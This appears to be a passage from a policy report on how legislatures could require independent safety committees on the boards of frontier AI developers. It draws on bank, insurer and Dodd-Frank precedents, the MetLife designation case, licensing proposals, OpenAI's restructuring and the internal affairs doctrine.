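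New York's amendment created this gap. The laboratory's model would have cost about $280 million to train at $2 per chip-hour, the rate assumed in the earlier compute estimates. That is above the original Act's $100 million threshold, so the laboratory would have had the Act's full duties. Under the amendment it has only the lighter ones, while the conglomerate is still fully covered.

Replacing every "and" with "or" would cover too many companies. If revenue or spending alone could meet the FRONTIER Act's test for a large developer, any company that had trained a frontier model and taken in $50 million over three years would qualify. If the law also dropped the compute test, it would cover most sizeable businesses in the country. The Illinois General Assembly has considered a bill with a narrower "or", which defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations or cost more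 than $100 million in computing. That definition would include an expensive model trained with unusually few operations, but the mid-sized company's model, which cost about $42 million, would meet neither condition.

The structure in Anthropic's framework is probably best for a safety committee mandate. It covers developers that meet a compute threshold and either a revenue or a spending threshold. The compute threshold excludes companies that do not train general-purpose models. The spending threshold includes developers that have not started selling, and they can afford a committee. Even at $50 million a year, the deliberately high figure used earlier, a committee with its own staff and testers would cost 2.5% of the hypothetical laboratory's AI spending.

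The laboratory might also come under a revenue test by accident, through interest on its cash. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act defines "gross revenues". If the laboratory kept $5 billion in the bank at 4% interest, it would receive $200 million a year. Companies usually report interest separately from revenue, but a regulator could argue that "gross" includes it. Three years of interest would total $600 million, twelve times the FRONTIER Act's $50 million threshold. Lawmakers would do better to settle this in the definition than to leave it to a court.

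### Gross revenue and AI revenue

Gross revenue is easy to check because it is usually the first line of a company's income statement. A revenue test also covers large companies with small AI businesses, such as the conglomerate. Including them is defensible if the test is meant to show which companies can afford to comply, since a parent with $80 billion in revenue can pay for its laboratory's audits, but less so if the aim is to find the developers most likely to cause a catastrophe.

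Revenue from AI is closer to that aim but much harder to measure. Suppose a software company with 20 million subscribers adds an AI assistant to its office programs and raises the monthly price from $25 to $30. The increase brings in $1.2 billion a year, which seems a natural estimate of the company's AI revenue. The company could instead claim that the assistant is free and the increase reflects other improvements, so its AI revenue is zero. A regulator could count all $7.2 billion in subscription revenue, on the grounds that customers now buy the package for the assistant. The first and third figures are above Anthropic's threshold of $500 million, and the second is below it.

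Adding spending as an alternative threshold makes this dispute less important, because a company training frontier models will usually spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development, however it classifies its sales. Spending can also be hard to allocate, for example when the same chips train models and serve customers. A developer would have to manipulate both figures to avoid a test that covers companies meeting either threshold, but only one to avoid a test that requires both.

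### The measuring period

The state laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year, which can leave a fast-growing developer uncovered for most of a year. Suppose a laboratory sells nothing in 2027, releases its first product in January 2028 and earns $3 billion by December. It becomes a large developer only on 1 January 2029. By then it may have released several models, and if a safety committee mandate used the same test, no committee would have reviewed them.

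The FRONTIER Act would classify a developer as large sooner, because developers must check their totals for the previous 36 months on the first day of each month. If the same laboratory had already spent $1 billion on AI and earned $60 million in January 2028, it would become large on 1 February. Once the Act's initial grace period had ended, the laboratory would have 90 days to publish its safety framework. That is a short time to recruit independent directors, so a law requiring a safety committee would need a longer period or an earlier trigger.

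A trigger based on planned spending would give more warning. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause would cover a company that spent only $300 million last year as soon as it planned to spend more than $1 billion this year. The company could then start forming a committee before the spending produced a model. A regulator would need evidence of the plan, such as a board-approved budget or a signed contract for computing. Otherwise, a developer could avoid coverage by keeping its plans vague.

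The measurement period also affects how easily a company can leave coverage. Under a calendar-year test with a $1 billion spending threshold, a developer that has spent $980 million by mid-December could stay below the threshold by delaying $30 million of work until January, or by delaying only the payment if the law counts money when the company pays it. A short delay matters less over 36 months because the spending usually stays inside the window. A developer that spent $1.2 billion evenly through 2027 and then cut back to $50 million a year would remain above the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold until the spring of 2030. This stability is useful for a board committee because the company could not abolish the committee after a single bad year for sales.

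### Checking a private company's figures

All these tests rely on figures that private companies, unlike listed ones, don't have to publish. After its buyout, the hypothetical developer would still be far above every threshold, so nobody would seriously dispute its status. A private company with revenue close to $500 million is harder to classify because the state may have no audited accounts to check.

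New York law and the FRONTIER Act require more of private developers than of listed ones in one area, ownership disclosure. A large developer must file a statement with the regulator before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. If it or its ultimate parent is private, the statement must name everyone who owns 5% or more of the developer, and everyone who did in the past five years. A listed developer must name only owners of 50% or more, presumably because federal securities law already requires most holders of more than 5% of a listed company to disclose their stakes. Going private would therefore slightly increase a developer's duties under these laws.

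But only companies that already count as large must file the ownership statement, and it contains no revenue or spending figures. A safety committee law could require every company that has trained a model above the compute threshold to file annual revenue and spending figures certified by an outside auditor. California already requires accounts from charities with $2 million in revenue, and a company that has spent more than $100 million on a training run can afford to provide them too.

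## Tying the board requirement to a licence or an official designation

Governments can more easily get accounts from a private company that needs their permission to operate. A US bank depends on federal deposit insurance, and an insurer cannot sell policies in a state without that state's licence. Either permission can carry conditions about the board of directors, which apply equally to family-owned and listed companies. Losing a licence is also a stronger sanction than losing a stock exchange listing, because it forces the company to stop doing business, which delisting does not.

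### Banks with insured deposits

Banks had audit committee rules of this kind nine years before Sarbanes-Oxley. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails, introduced them in 1993 under a law Congress passed after the savings and loan crisis. The rules depend on a bank's total assets rather than on whether it is listed, because the failure of an unlisted bank costs the insurance fund as much as that of a listed one.

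The current rule is in the eCFR's *Audit committees*. The FDIC's *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds* raised the thresholds on 1 January 2026.

| Total assets | Independent committee members until end of 2025 | Since 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $500 million | No requirement | No requirement |
| $500 million to under $1 billion | A majority | No requirement |
| $1 billion to under $5 billion | All | A majority |
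| $5 billion or more | All | All |

Where the rule requires only a majority, the other members must still be outside directors, meaning they have not worked for the bank or an affiliate in the past financial year. Above $5 billion, the committee must also include people with banking or financial expertise, have access to its own lawyers and exclude the bank's large customers.

A similar exclusion would suit AI developers, which get much of their money and computing power from a few large technology companies. An executive of a cloud provider may have no ties to a developer's management but still profit whenever the developer trains another large model.

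The new thresholds completely exempted nearly 800 banks from the rules. The FDIC wanted to stop inflation from bringing ever smaller banks under the rules, but it raised the internal-control threshold by more than prices had risen, from the $1 billion it set in 2005 to $5 billion. It chose $5 billion partly so that the strictest rules would cover about 7% of banks, roughly the same share as in 1993. Those banks hold about 89% of the industry's assets. From October 2027, the thresholds will rise with consumer prices, normally every two years, but a compute threshold could not be adjusted using a price index.

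The FDIC also reported that small banks, particularly rural ones, often struggled to find people willing and able to serve on an audit committee. A regulator can let a bank with between $1 billion and $5 billion in assets have fewer independent members if it has had real difficulty recruiting them. Larger banks get no exception. AI developers might also struggle to recruit independent directors, because many people who understand frontier models work for a developer or own shares in one. A hardship exception would make sense for a new developer, but OpenAI could afford to search for directors and train them.

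### Insurers, including those with no shares

Each US state supervises the insurers based there. State regulators draft common rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which reviewed Sarbanes-Oxley and adapted parts of it for insurers in 2006. The resulting rule covers mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders and have no shares to list.

The required share of independent audit committee members rises with the insurer's premiums in the previous calendar year. The Virginia Administrative Code's *Requirements for Audit Committees* sets no minimum for premiums up to $300 million, then requires at least half for premiums up to $500 million and at least three-quarters above that. The Washington Administrative Code's *Requirements as to Company Reports and Annual Statements* uses the same scale. A mutual insurer with $400 million in premiums and a committee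 of four would need two independent members, and a third if its premiums grew to $600 million.

Regulators negotiated these tiers with the industry. According to the NAIC's *Annual Financial Reporting Model Regulation (#205)* (2014), a history of the rule, industry representatives warned that smaller insurers might not find qualified independent members. The regulators kept the committee requirement but weakened it by adopting the sliding scale and allowing insurers with premiums below $500 million to apply for a waiver. They also dropped a proposal for auditors to attest to insurers' internal controls, which, according to an industry study, accounted for about 74% of the external costs.

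Two other features could carry over to an AI law. Insurers that already comply with Sarbanes-Oxley are exempt, as are their wholly owned subsidiaries, so the state rule covers insurers that the listing rule misses without duplicating that rule. The state can also demand a more independent committee from an insurer of any size that gets into financial trouble. An AI regulator could have a similar power after a serious safety incident.

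### Risk committees at unlisted bank holding companies

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress required risk committees only at large "publicly traded" bank holding companies, the parents of banks. The threshold in section 165(h) was originally $10 billion in assets and is now $50 billion, according to the U.S. Code's *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*.

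The Federal Reserve, which supervises these companies, nevertheless extended the requirement to unlisted ones. Section 165(b) separately required it to set overall risk management requirements for holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets, and that provision did not refer to public trading (Simpson Thacher, 2014). The Federal Reserve's 2014 rules required a risk committee at listed companies with at least $10 billion and at all companies with at least $50 billion. The rules treated foreign banks the same way, requiring a committee to oversee their US operations (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Enhanced Prudential Standards*, 2014).

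A single $50 billion threshold now applies to both listed and unlisted holding companies. Congress has since raised the section 165(b) threshold to $250 billion, although the Federal Reserve can extend that section's standards to companies with at least $100 billion. For unlisted companies between $50 billion and $100 billion, the Federal Reserve presumably relies on its general authority over bank holding companies. A regulator that already supervises an industry can often find a legal basis for extending a board rule to unlisted companies when Congress limited it to listed ones. The SEC has no comparable authority over private AI developers.

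The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies* (2023) also shows how to test independence without a listing. The risk committee's chair must be independent. At a listed company, the chair must meet the SEC's definition, which refers to the exchange's standards. An unlisted company must show the Federal Reserve that its chair would qualify under an exchange's standards if the company were listed. A law requiring safety committees could use the same test.

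In other respects the rule requires less than the audit committee rule. Only the chair has to be independent, and only one member needs experience of managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. But the committee must have no other job, meet at least quarterly and receive regular reports from a chief risk officer, who answers to both the committee and the chief executive. A chief safety officer with the same two reporting lines could tell the committee about a dangerous test result without going through the chief executive.

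A company has about two years to comply after its average assets reach $50 billion, and it stays covered until they have been below that figure for four consecutive quarters. A similarly slow exit would be useful in a rule for AI developers, but two years is far too long to wait for a developer to set up a safety committee.

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows that these requirements achieve little if the regulator doesn't enforce them. The bank's parent had a risk committee, yet went about eight months of 2022 without a working chief risk officer. In its own review a month after the failure, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's board and management, as well as supervisors for not forcing them to fix known problems quickly enough.

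### Designation and the MetLife case

A company that needs a licence must apply for it and wait for approval before operating. Under a designation scheme, a company can operate without prior approval and takes on extra duties only after an agency finds that it meets a legal standard and designates it. The agency therefore has to justify its decision about each company, and the company can challenge that decision in court.

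Under Dodd-Frank, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, can designate a financial company that is not a bank if the company's distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability. Designation places the company under Federal Reserve supervision. A designated company that is publicly traded must also have a risk committee within a year. The Council designated four companies: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife.

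MetLife, a life insurer, learned in July 2013 that the Council had begun a detailed review, and the Council designated it in December 2014. MetLife sued. In *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), a federal district court in Washington cancelled the designation for three main reasons:

- The Council's published guidance had committed it to assessing how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. For MetLife, it assumed the distress and considered only the consequences.
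- It had also assumed that MetLife's failure would cause serious losses at other firms, without properly estimating them.
- It had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife.

The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in January 2018 under a new administration. By October of that year, the Council had released the other three companies too.

The risk committee requirement had meanwhile made little progress. The Federal Reserve (2014) left designated companies out of its main rule and said it would set their standards later, by separate orders or rules. It proposed governance standards for the insurers in June 2016, after MetLife had won its court case, and never adopted them. MetLife was therefore designated for fifteen months without a final risk committee rule.

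An AI agency would face more severe versions of the same difficulties. MetLife's designation came seventeen months after the detailed review began, and a frontier developer can release several models in that time. The likelihood of harm would also be harder to estimate, because the Council had records of past insurance failures, whereas nobody can reliably calculate the chance that a particular laboratory will cause a catastrophe. If a statute required that calculation, the agency would probably lose in court.

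Congress could reduce the risk by letting the agency designate a developer when tests show that its models have dangerous capabilities, without estimating how likely a disaster is. Congress should also specify whether the agency must consider the cost to the developer. If such questions are left to guidance, the answers can change from one administration to the next. In 2019 the Council committed to weighing costs and the likelihood of distress before designating a company, and in 2023 it withdrew both commitments.

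Designation is still useful for companies that a numerical threshold misses, such as one that distils a dangerous model from somebody else's. The European Commission can already designate models below the EU's compute threshold. A safety committee law could use a fixed threshold for most developers and keep designation for the exceptions, where a delay in designating the company would do less damage than leaving it out.

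### Licensing proposals for AI

Licensing AI developers had prominent supporters in 2023. In May, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured a new agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable models. In September, the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for legislation. Their framework proposed an independent oversight body to license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The body could audit applicants, which would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents.

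The framework did not require a board committee, but a risk management condition could easily have included that requirement. It gave GPT-4 as an example of a sophisticated model and set no numerical threshold. The example was reasonable in 2023, but models at GPT-4's level are now far behind the frontier.

Congress never enacted the framework, and Altman changed his position. In May 2025, he told senators that requiring government approval before releasing powerful AI would be disastrous. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced that September, is closer to a condition of market access than to a full licence. It would bar companies from deploying models trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a federal testing programme.

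The FRONTIER Act licenses evaluators, not the developers they assess. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for assessing developers' safety measures that covers its methods and its staff's technical qualifications. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must revoke the licence if, among other grounds, the evaluator loses its independence or its methods become obsolete. An evaluator can also lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to act on its advice.

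The FRONTIER Act lets the developer choose among licensed evaluators, so its management could pick the most accommodating one. Sarbanes-Oxley also requires auditors to register, but an independent board committee hires them. A safety committee could hire the evaluator in the same way.

The Act requires developers to register, not to obtain a licence. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, a large frontier developer must renew its ownership statement every year and pay a fee. The bill does not expressly allow the Under Secretary to reject a complete statement because the developer is badly governed, so a developer that files its details and pays is entitled to keep operating.

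Congress could turn the register into a limited licence by requiring each statement to name the members of an independent safety committee and letting the Under Secretary refuse statements that don't. It would also need a larger penalty, because the fine for operating without a current statement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, less than a tenth of the $50 million a well-funded committee might cost. The Attorney General could also seek a court order, which would be a more serious threat to a developer that wanted to keep selling its models.

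The Act's emergency orders are closer to designation, because the Secretary of Commerce must make a finding about a particular model. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that the Secretary could suspend a model provisionally for 45 days, or for 90 days under a final order, and could renew a final order only after a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing the risk, the finding must apply them, whereas the Council ignored its own guidance in MetLife's case. These orders could stop a dangerous release, but they are too short-lived to support a permanent change to the board.

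Anthropic's draft bill would give the government less authority on both points. Hashim reports that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. The court would decide without deferring to the department. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

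### What a licence would add

Congress would still need a coverage trigger to define which activity requires a licence, most likely training a model above a compute threshold. Distilled models would be as hard to cover as they are without a licence. The advantages of a licence are in timing and enforcement.

A licence is tied to an activity, so it would apply equally to a listed company, a private laboratory and a nonprofit, whatever their revenue. If developers needed the licence before starting a training run, the committee would exist months before there was a model to release.

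The regulator can also withdraw a licence, and a developer that lost its licence would still be subject to the law, unlike a company that delists. The burden of proof would also fall on the developer, which would have to show that its directors were independent before it could train the model. It would bear the cost of any delay caused by missing documents.

However, the threat to withdraw a licence may not be very credible. Shutting down a model that hospitals, banks and government departments use every day would harm people who had done nothing wrong, and a regulator would hesitate to do it over a vacant committee seat. A better sanction would be to refuse permission for new training runs while leaving existing models on sale, which would put pressure on the developer without cutting off its customers.

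### Barriers to entry, political leverage and capture

Established developers could gain from a licence that newcomers struggle to get. A laboratory renting 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each pays $2.4 million a day, so a 90-day licensing delay would cost it $216 million if the chips sat idle. A large company could use its chips for other work in the meantime.

Congress could limit this disadvantage by giving the regulator a deadline, after which an undecided application would count as approved. It could also phase in the committee's independence, as state insurance rules do according to an insurer's size. Companies training models below the compute threshold would not need a licence. Some disadvantage would remain, but a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on computing can also plan for the application process.

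A more serious objection is that an official who can refuse a licence can put political pressure on a developer that criticises the government or declines a contract, just by threatening to refuse one. Hashim thinks the weak enforcement powers in Anthropic's draft reflect the company's experience of being targeted by a "capricious executive branch". The FRONTIER Act gives the emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce, a member of the president's cabinet, who also appoints the Under Secretary.

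An independent commission would offer some protection, but less than it once seemed to, because President Trump dismissed members of several such commissions in 2025. Narrow criteria would probably help more. Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and honest experts could disagree widely about that. A regulator could much more easily establish whether a committee has five members and whether any of them has taken fees from the company. If the law required the regulator to grant a licence whenever the committee met such tests, and let courts enforce that duty quickly, an official would have little room to punish a critic.

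Under that solution, the regulator could check only the committee's membership, so it could not refuse a licence to a company with reckless plans if the committee was properly independent. The committee itself would have to stop the company, or the government would have to use a separate emergency power.

The last objection is that the regulator could be captured, meaning it would come to serve the industry it supervises. This risk is especially high for an AI regulator because it would need to hire from a small group of experts whom developers can pay far more. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff, partly to stop people moving between that body and the industry.

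The FDIC's experience gives some reason for both worry and reassurance. The agency received more than 100 comment letters on its 2025 proposal, mostly from community banks, many of which would save money, and it adopted the audit thresholds as proposed. But it declined requests to set the upper threshold at $10 billion instead of $5 billion. The FDIC has a reason to resist such pressure, since its insurance fund pays when banks fail. An AI licensing body would bear none of the losses from a bad decision, so Congress would need to give it some other reason to be careful, such as public reports on every licence it grants and regular outside audits.

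## Which company in the group, and which legislature

A coverage trigger identifies a developer, but a frontier developer is often several companies with separate boards. One may employ the researchers, another may own the model, and a third may sell it. A law requiring a safety committee therefore has to specify which company's board must form it. The legislature also needs authority over that board, and it does not automatically get that authority when the developer has offices in the state.

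### Subsidiaries, parents and controlling owners

In a large group, the simplest rule, which would put the committee at the company that trains the model, would achieve little. Alphabet owns all of Google DeepMind, so it can replace DeepMind's directors at any time, including any who refused to approve a new Gemini model. A DeepMind committee would also have no authority over the other parts of Google that build the models into search, phones and cloud services.

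The committee would therefore have to be part of Alphabet's board, with authority over every company Alphabet controls. Alphabet's audit committee already covers the whole group. But Alphabet's directors also oversee advertising, cloud computing and self-driving cars, and may know little about AI safety. The law could require some committee members to have relevant expertise, as the FDIC does for audit committees at large banks.

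Moving the committee to the parent works less well for xAI, because Elon Musk chooses most of SpaceX's directors, including ones who would count as independent. A stricter law could reserve the committee's seats for directors elected by the other shareholders. A laboratory with a single owner has no other shareholders, so someone else, perhaps a regulator, would have to approve the members.

A limited liability company may have no board. Delaware lets the owners manage the company themselves, and lets their operating agreement remove the duties of loyalty and care that directors of a corporation owe. The audit committee rule applies instead to the board of the managing member, but that member may be an individual, who has no board. A safety committee law would therefore have to require the company to establish a committee in its operating agreement. It should also give the committee's members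 a duty that the agreement cannot remove, because otherwise the owner could bind them by contract to follow orders.

Suppose a foreign parent company trains its models in Paris and sells them through a subsidiary in San Francisco. A committee at the subsidiary could refuse to sell a model in the United States, but it could not stop the training or a release elsewhere. The Federal Reserve accepts a similar limit when it requires foreign banks to have a committee for their US operations. Accepting this limit makes more sense for banks, because their American branches and loans are physically within the regulator's reach, whereas anyone might download a model from a server abroad.

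### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit foundation rather than to the company that sells ChatGPT. That company, OpenAI Group PBC, has run the business under the foundation's control since OpenAI restructured in October 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

The attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted on this before they agreed not to oppose the reorganisation. Both relied on charity law. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state, even if they incorporated elsewhere. The main terms appear in both the Delaware announcement and the California Attorney General's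 *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The committee oversees how OpenAI and its controlled affiliates develop and deploy models. It can require safety measures or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. The chair may attend all the company's board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
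- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.

A committee of one organisation does not automatically have power over another's decisions. The California memorandum therefore required the foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. The attorney general must receive the contract and any material amendments.

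The terms leave some room to weaken the committee. Only its chair has to stay off the company's board. Delaware required just one more foundation director to do the same within a year, so most of the committee could serve on both boards. The foundation's board defines the committee's powers and can change them if it notifies the attorneys general. Neither document expressly gives them a veto. The foundation's control also depends on a special class of shares, called Class N, that its board may choose to give up. California gets at least 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, which is long enough to prepare a lawsuit.

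Critics disagreed about how much the attorneys general had achieved. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from the campaign Not For Private Gain, counted 20 concessions and called the revised plan a substantial improvement on the original, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The new terms can't settle Weissman's objection, which concerns how the foundation behaved under its old powers. But they give the committee a much clearer right to stop a release than most developers' boards have given anyone.

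OpenAI's existing safety committee would not satisfy a law that required a committee at the company that trains the model, so OpenAI would have to set up a second one. When the company lists, its audit committee will have to sit at the company, because that is the listed issuer. The memorandum already requires an independent audit and risk committee there. A safety committee law could instead accept a committee at any organisation that controls the developer, provided that the committee's decisions bind every company in the group.

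Other states could not easily obtain similar terms from other developers. The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI, unlike Anthropic and SpaceX, began as a charity.

### Tests of control

A law must define control to identify the organisation at the top of a group. Ownership of more than half the shares is easy to check, but that test would miss the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all the company's directors but received only about a quarter of its shares.

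A test based on the power to appoint most directors would include the foundation. Applied literally, it would also treat Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as Anthropic's parent. The trustees choose directors but do not run the business, so the committee would probably work better on Anthropic's own board. The law could require the committee at the highest organisation whose board actually oversees model development.

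A lower ownership threshold would count more companies as parents, including some that do not control the developer. US banking law treats a holding of 25% of any class of voting shares as control. A similar test based on all shares, voting or not, would have made Microsoft a parent of OpenAI after the reorganisation, when Microsoft owned about 27%, even though only the foundation could appoint directors. Securities regulations use a more flexible standard, the power to direct a company's management and policies through shares, a contract or any other means. This could include a cloud provider whose contract let it veto a developer's plans. But a flexible standard is harder to apply in advance, and a developer should know before it starts training which board needs a committee.

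### The FRONTIER Act's missing word

Affiliation is broader than control. A company's affiliates normally include its parent, its subsidiaries and any other company with the same parent. Securities rules define an affiliate as one that "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries", controls the company, is controlled by it or has the same controller.

The FRONTIER Act, in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, leaves the word "directly" out of its definition of an affiliate. An affiliate is an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", is controlled by the other through "such intermediary", or is under common control with it through "such intermediary". Read literally, this includes a company's grandparent but not its direct parent. The bill does not define control.

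| Relationship | Affiliates under the bill's wording? |
|---|---|
| SpaceX and xAI, if the parent company SpaceX bought still stands between them | Yes |
| That intermediate parent and xAI | No |
| The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, in which it holds the controlling shares | No |
| Two subsidiaries that one parent owns directly | Unclear, because the parent might count as the intermediary |

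The omission could change which companies count as large. Suppose a laboratory has spent $700 million on AI in the past three years and earned $60 million, and another division of its parent has spent $400 million on AI. If the parent owns the laboratory through a holding company, their combined spending under the bill is $1.1 billion, and the laboratory is a large frontier developer. If the parent owns it directly, only the laboratory's $700 million counts, and it is not large. A group near the threshold could therefore avoid being classified as a large frontier developer by dissolving a holding company.

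This is almost certainly a mistake. The same bill refers to its numbered definitions by letter, which suggests that the drafters reorganised the text in a hurry. A court might read direct control into the definition, since the literal result makes little sense. But it might hesitate to add words that Congress left out, because affiliates can face fines of up to $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order, and wilful violations are crimes. Inserting "directly or indirectly" would solve the problem.

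### Dividing training, ownership and sales

A group could also avoid a narrow definition of a developer by dividing its work among subsidiaries. One could train a model, a second could own its weights (the numerical values that training produces) and a third could sell access to it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, only the company that trains the model is a frontier developer. It must publish a safety report when it deploys the model, and the bill defines deploying as making the model available to a "third party". The bill does not specify whether another company in the same group counts as a third party. If it does not count, a developer that leaves sales to that company has arguably never deployed the model, and the company selling it is not a frontier developer. A safety committee with authority only over the developer's deployments would then have no releases to vote on.

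Selling the weights to an outsider would create a larger gap, because a buyer that had never trained a frontier model would not become a frontier developer. A large developer must update its ownership statement by the date it transfers a model, so the government would learn of the sale, but the seller's duties would not pass to the buyer.

The bill's clause limiting state law defines a developer more broadly, to include anyone who "owns" an AI model. States therefore could not impose certain duties on the buyer, and the bill's own duties would not apply to the buyer either.

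The drafters were more careful about emergency orders. An order against a developer also binds its affiliates, its successors and anyone who knowingly helps with the suspended activity. Unless the order provides otherwise, it extends to modified versions of the model, and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. A safety committee law could borrow this approach and make four changes to a definition based on training:

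- A developer would include anyone who trains a covered model, pays someone else to train it, or acquires control of its weights before its public release.
- All companies under direct or indirect common control would count as one developer.
- The committee would have authority over training, internal use, transfers of weights and releases throughout the group.
- A buyer would need its own committee before it received the weights.

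The reference to public release is meant to exclude the thousands of firms that download a published model. A cloud company that only stores the weights for a customer would also need an exemption. These changes would not reach independent companies that cooperated without common control, but New York's phrase about persons "acting in concert" could cover them.

### The internal affairs doctrine

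Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in California, but both are incorporated in Delaware. Under the internal affairs doctrine, only the law of the state of incorporation governs relations among a company, its directors and its shareholders. A company with investors and offices in thirty states therefore doesn't have to follow thirty different rules for electing its board.

The leading case involved Examen, a Delaware company. VantagePoint, a venture capital firm, owned 83% of Examen's preferred shares and wanted to block a merger. Under Delaware law, the preferred and ordinary shareholders voted together, which gave VantagePoint about 14% of the votes. California law would have let the preferred shareholders vote separately, which would have given VantagePoint a veto.

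California applied its rule to companies from other states if more than half their business, measured by property, payroll and sales, was in California and Californians held more than half their voting shares. In *VantagePoint Venture Partners 1996 v. Examen, Inc* (2005), Justice Holland, writing for the Delaware Supreme Court, held that only Delaware law applied. A company might meet California's conditions one year and not the next, so nobody could be sure which rules governed its votes. Holland also relied on the US Constitution, reasoning that directors have a right to know which law will apply to them and that a state has no interest in regulating the internal affairs of companies from elsewhere. The court allowed exceptions only in the "rarest situations".

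California's courts do not have to accept Delaware's reading of the Constitution. In 1982 a California appeals court applied the same statute to a Utah company. Holland noted that another California panel later questioned that decision, but a California lawyer writing on JD Supra was not convinced that the state's courts would follow *VantagePoint*. Kirkland & Ellis likewise thought that the case had not completely settled the matter for private companies, and advised investors to consider where a company is incorporated before buying its shares (*Delaware Supreme Court Holds California Corporate Long-Arm Statute Violates Internal Affairs Doctrine*, 2005). The outcome may depend on which court hears the dispute first.

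### California's board diversity laws

California later tried to regulate boards directly. A 2018 law, SB 826, required public companies headquartered in the state to have at least one to three women on their boards, depending on board size. A 2020 law, AB 979, added a similar requirement for directors from under-represented communities, with fines of $100,000 for a first violation and $300,000 for later ones. Both laws applied to companies headquartered in California, wherever they were incorporated.

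Courts stopped both laws, but for reasons that would not affect a safety committee. A state judge found that SB 826 violated the equal protection clause of California's constitution (Milstead, 2022, *California Trial Court Strikes Down Women on Boards Law*). Another state court blocked AB 979, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held in *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. Weber* (2023) that it set an unconstitutional racial quota. Appeals in the state cases were still pending in June 2023, according to Cooley PubCo (2023).

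The challengers had also raised the internal affairs doctrine. *New Challenge Filed To California Board Quota Laws* describes their argument that the statutes openly applied "to the exclusion" of the law of the state of incorporation. The federal court dismissed that claim at an earlier hearing and did not revisit it in its 2023 decision. The dismissal is mildly encouraging for a state that wants to regulate boards, but it does not settle how strong the argument is. A requirement for independent directors does not classify directors by race or sex, so its opponents would have to rely much more heavily on the internal affairs doctrine.

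### What a state could still require

Delaware could require safety committees at the companies it charters, including Anthropic and OpenAI. But a company can usually move its incorporation elsewhere if its board and a majority of shareholders approve. SpaceX moved from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, two weeks after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, another of his companies. Delaware also earns a large part of its budget from incorporation fees, so it has a strong reason not to pass a law that might drive companies away.

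A law based on where a developer has its headquarters, as the diversity laws were, would still apply if the developer reincorporated elsewhere, but the developer could avoid it by moving its headquarters. A law based on sales would be harder to avoid, because few developers could give up their customers in California.

The doctrine also has limits that a state could use. It covers relations inside the company, and Holland's opinion notes that it does not apply to outsiders' rights, such as those in contract and tort. In *Lidow v. Superior Court* (Boren, 2012), a California appeals court applied California law to an officer's claim that his Delaware company had forced him out in retaliation. California could therefore protect a safety chief who objects to a release, even at a company incorporated elsewhere.

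A state could extend this reasoning by regulating the release instead of the board. It might prohibit the sale of a frontier model in the state unless people independent of the developer's management had approved it, and let the developer choose whether those people were directors, trustees or outside experts. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although most of the affected farms were in other states. California defended the ban as a rule about products sold within its borders, and a state could defend a rule on frontier models the same way. A court would be more suspicious of a sales rule that specified the number of directors, how shareholders elect them and how long they serve, because that rule would in effect be a board mandate.

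### What Congress can do and the SEC cannot do alone

The Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate and foreign commerce, and a valid federal law overrides conflicting state company law. Congress used this power for the audit committee rule. Selling AI models across the country is interstate commerce. A laboratory that has sold nothing still buys chips, computing and labour in national markets, so Congress could very probably regulate its board too. This is why the FRONTIER Act limits its definition of a developer to entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce".

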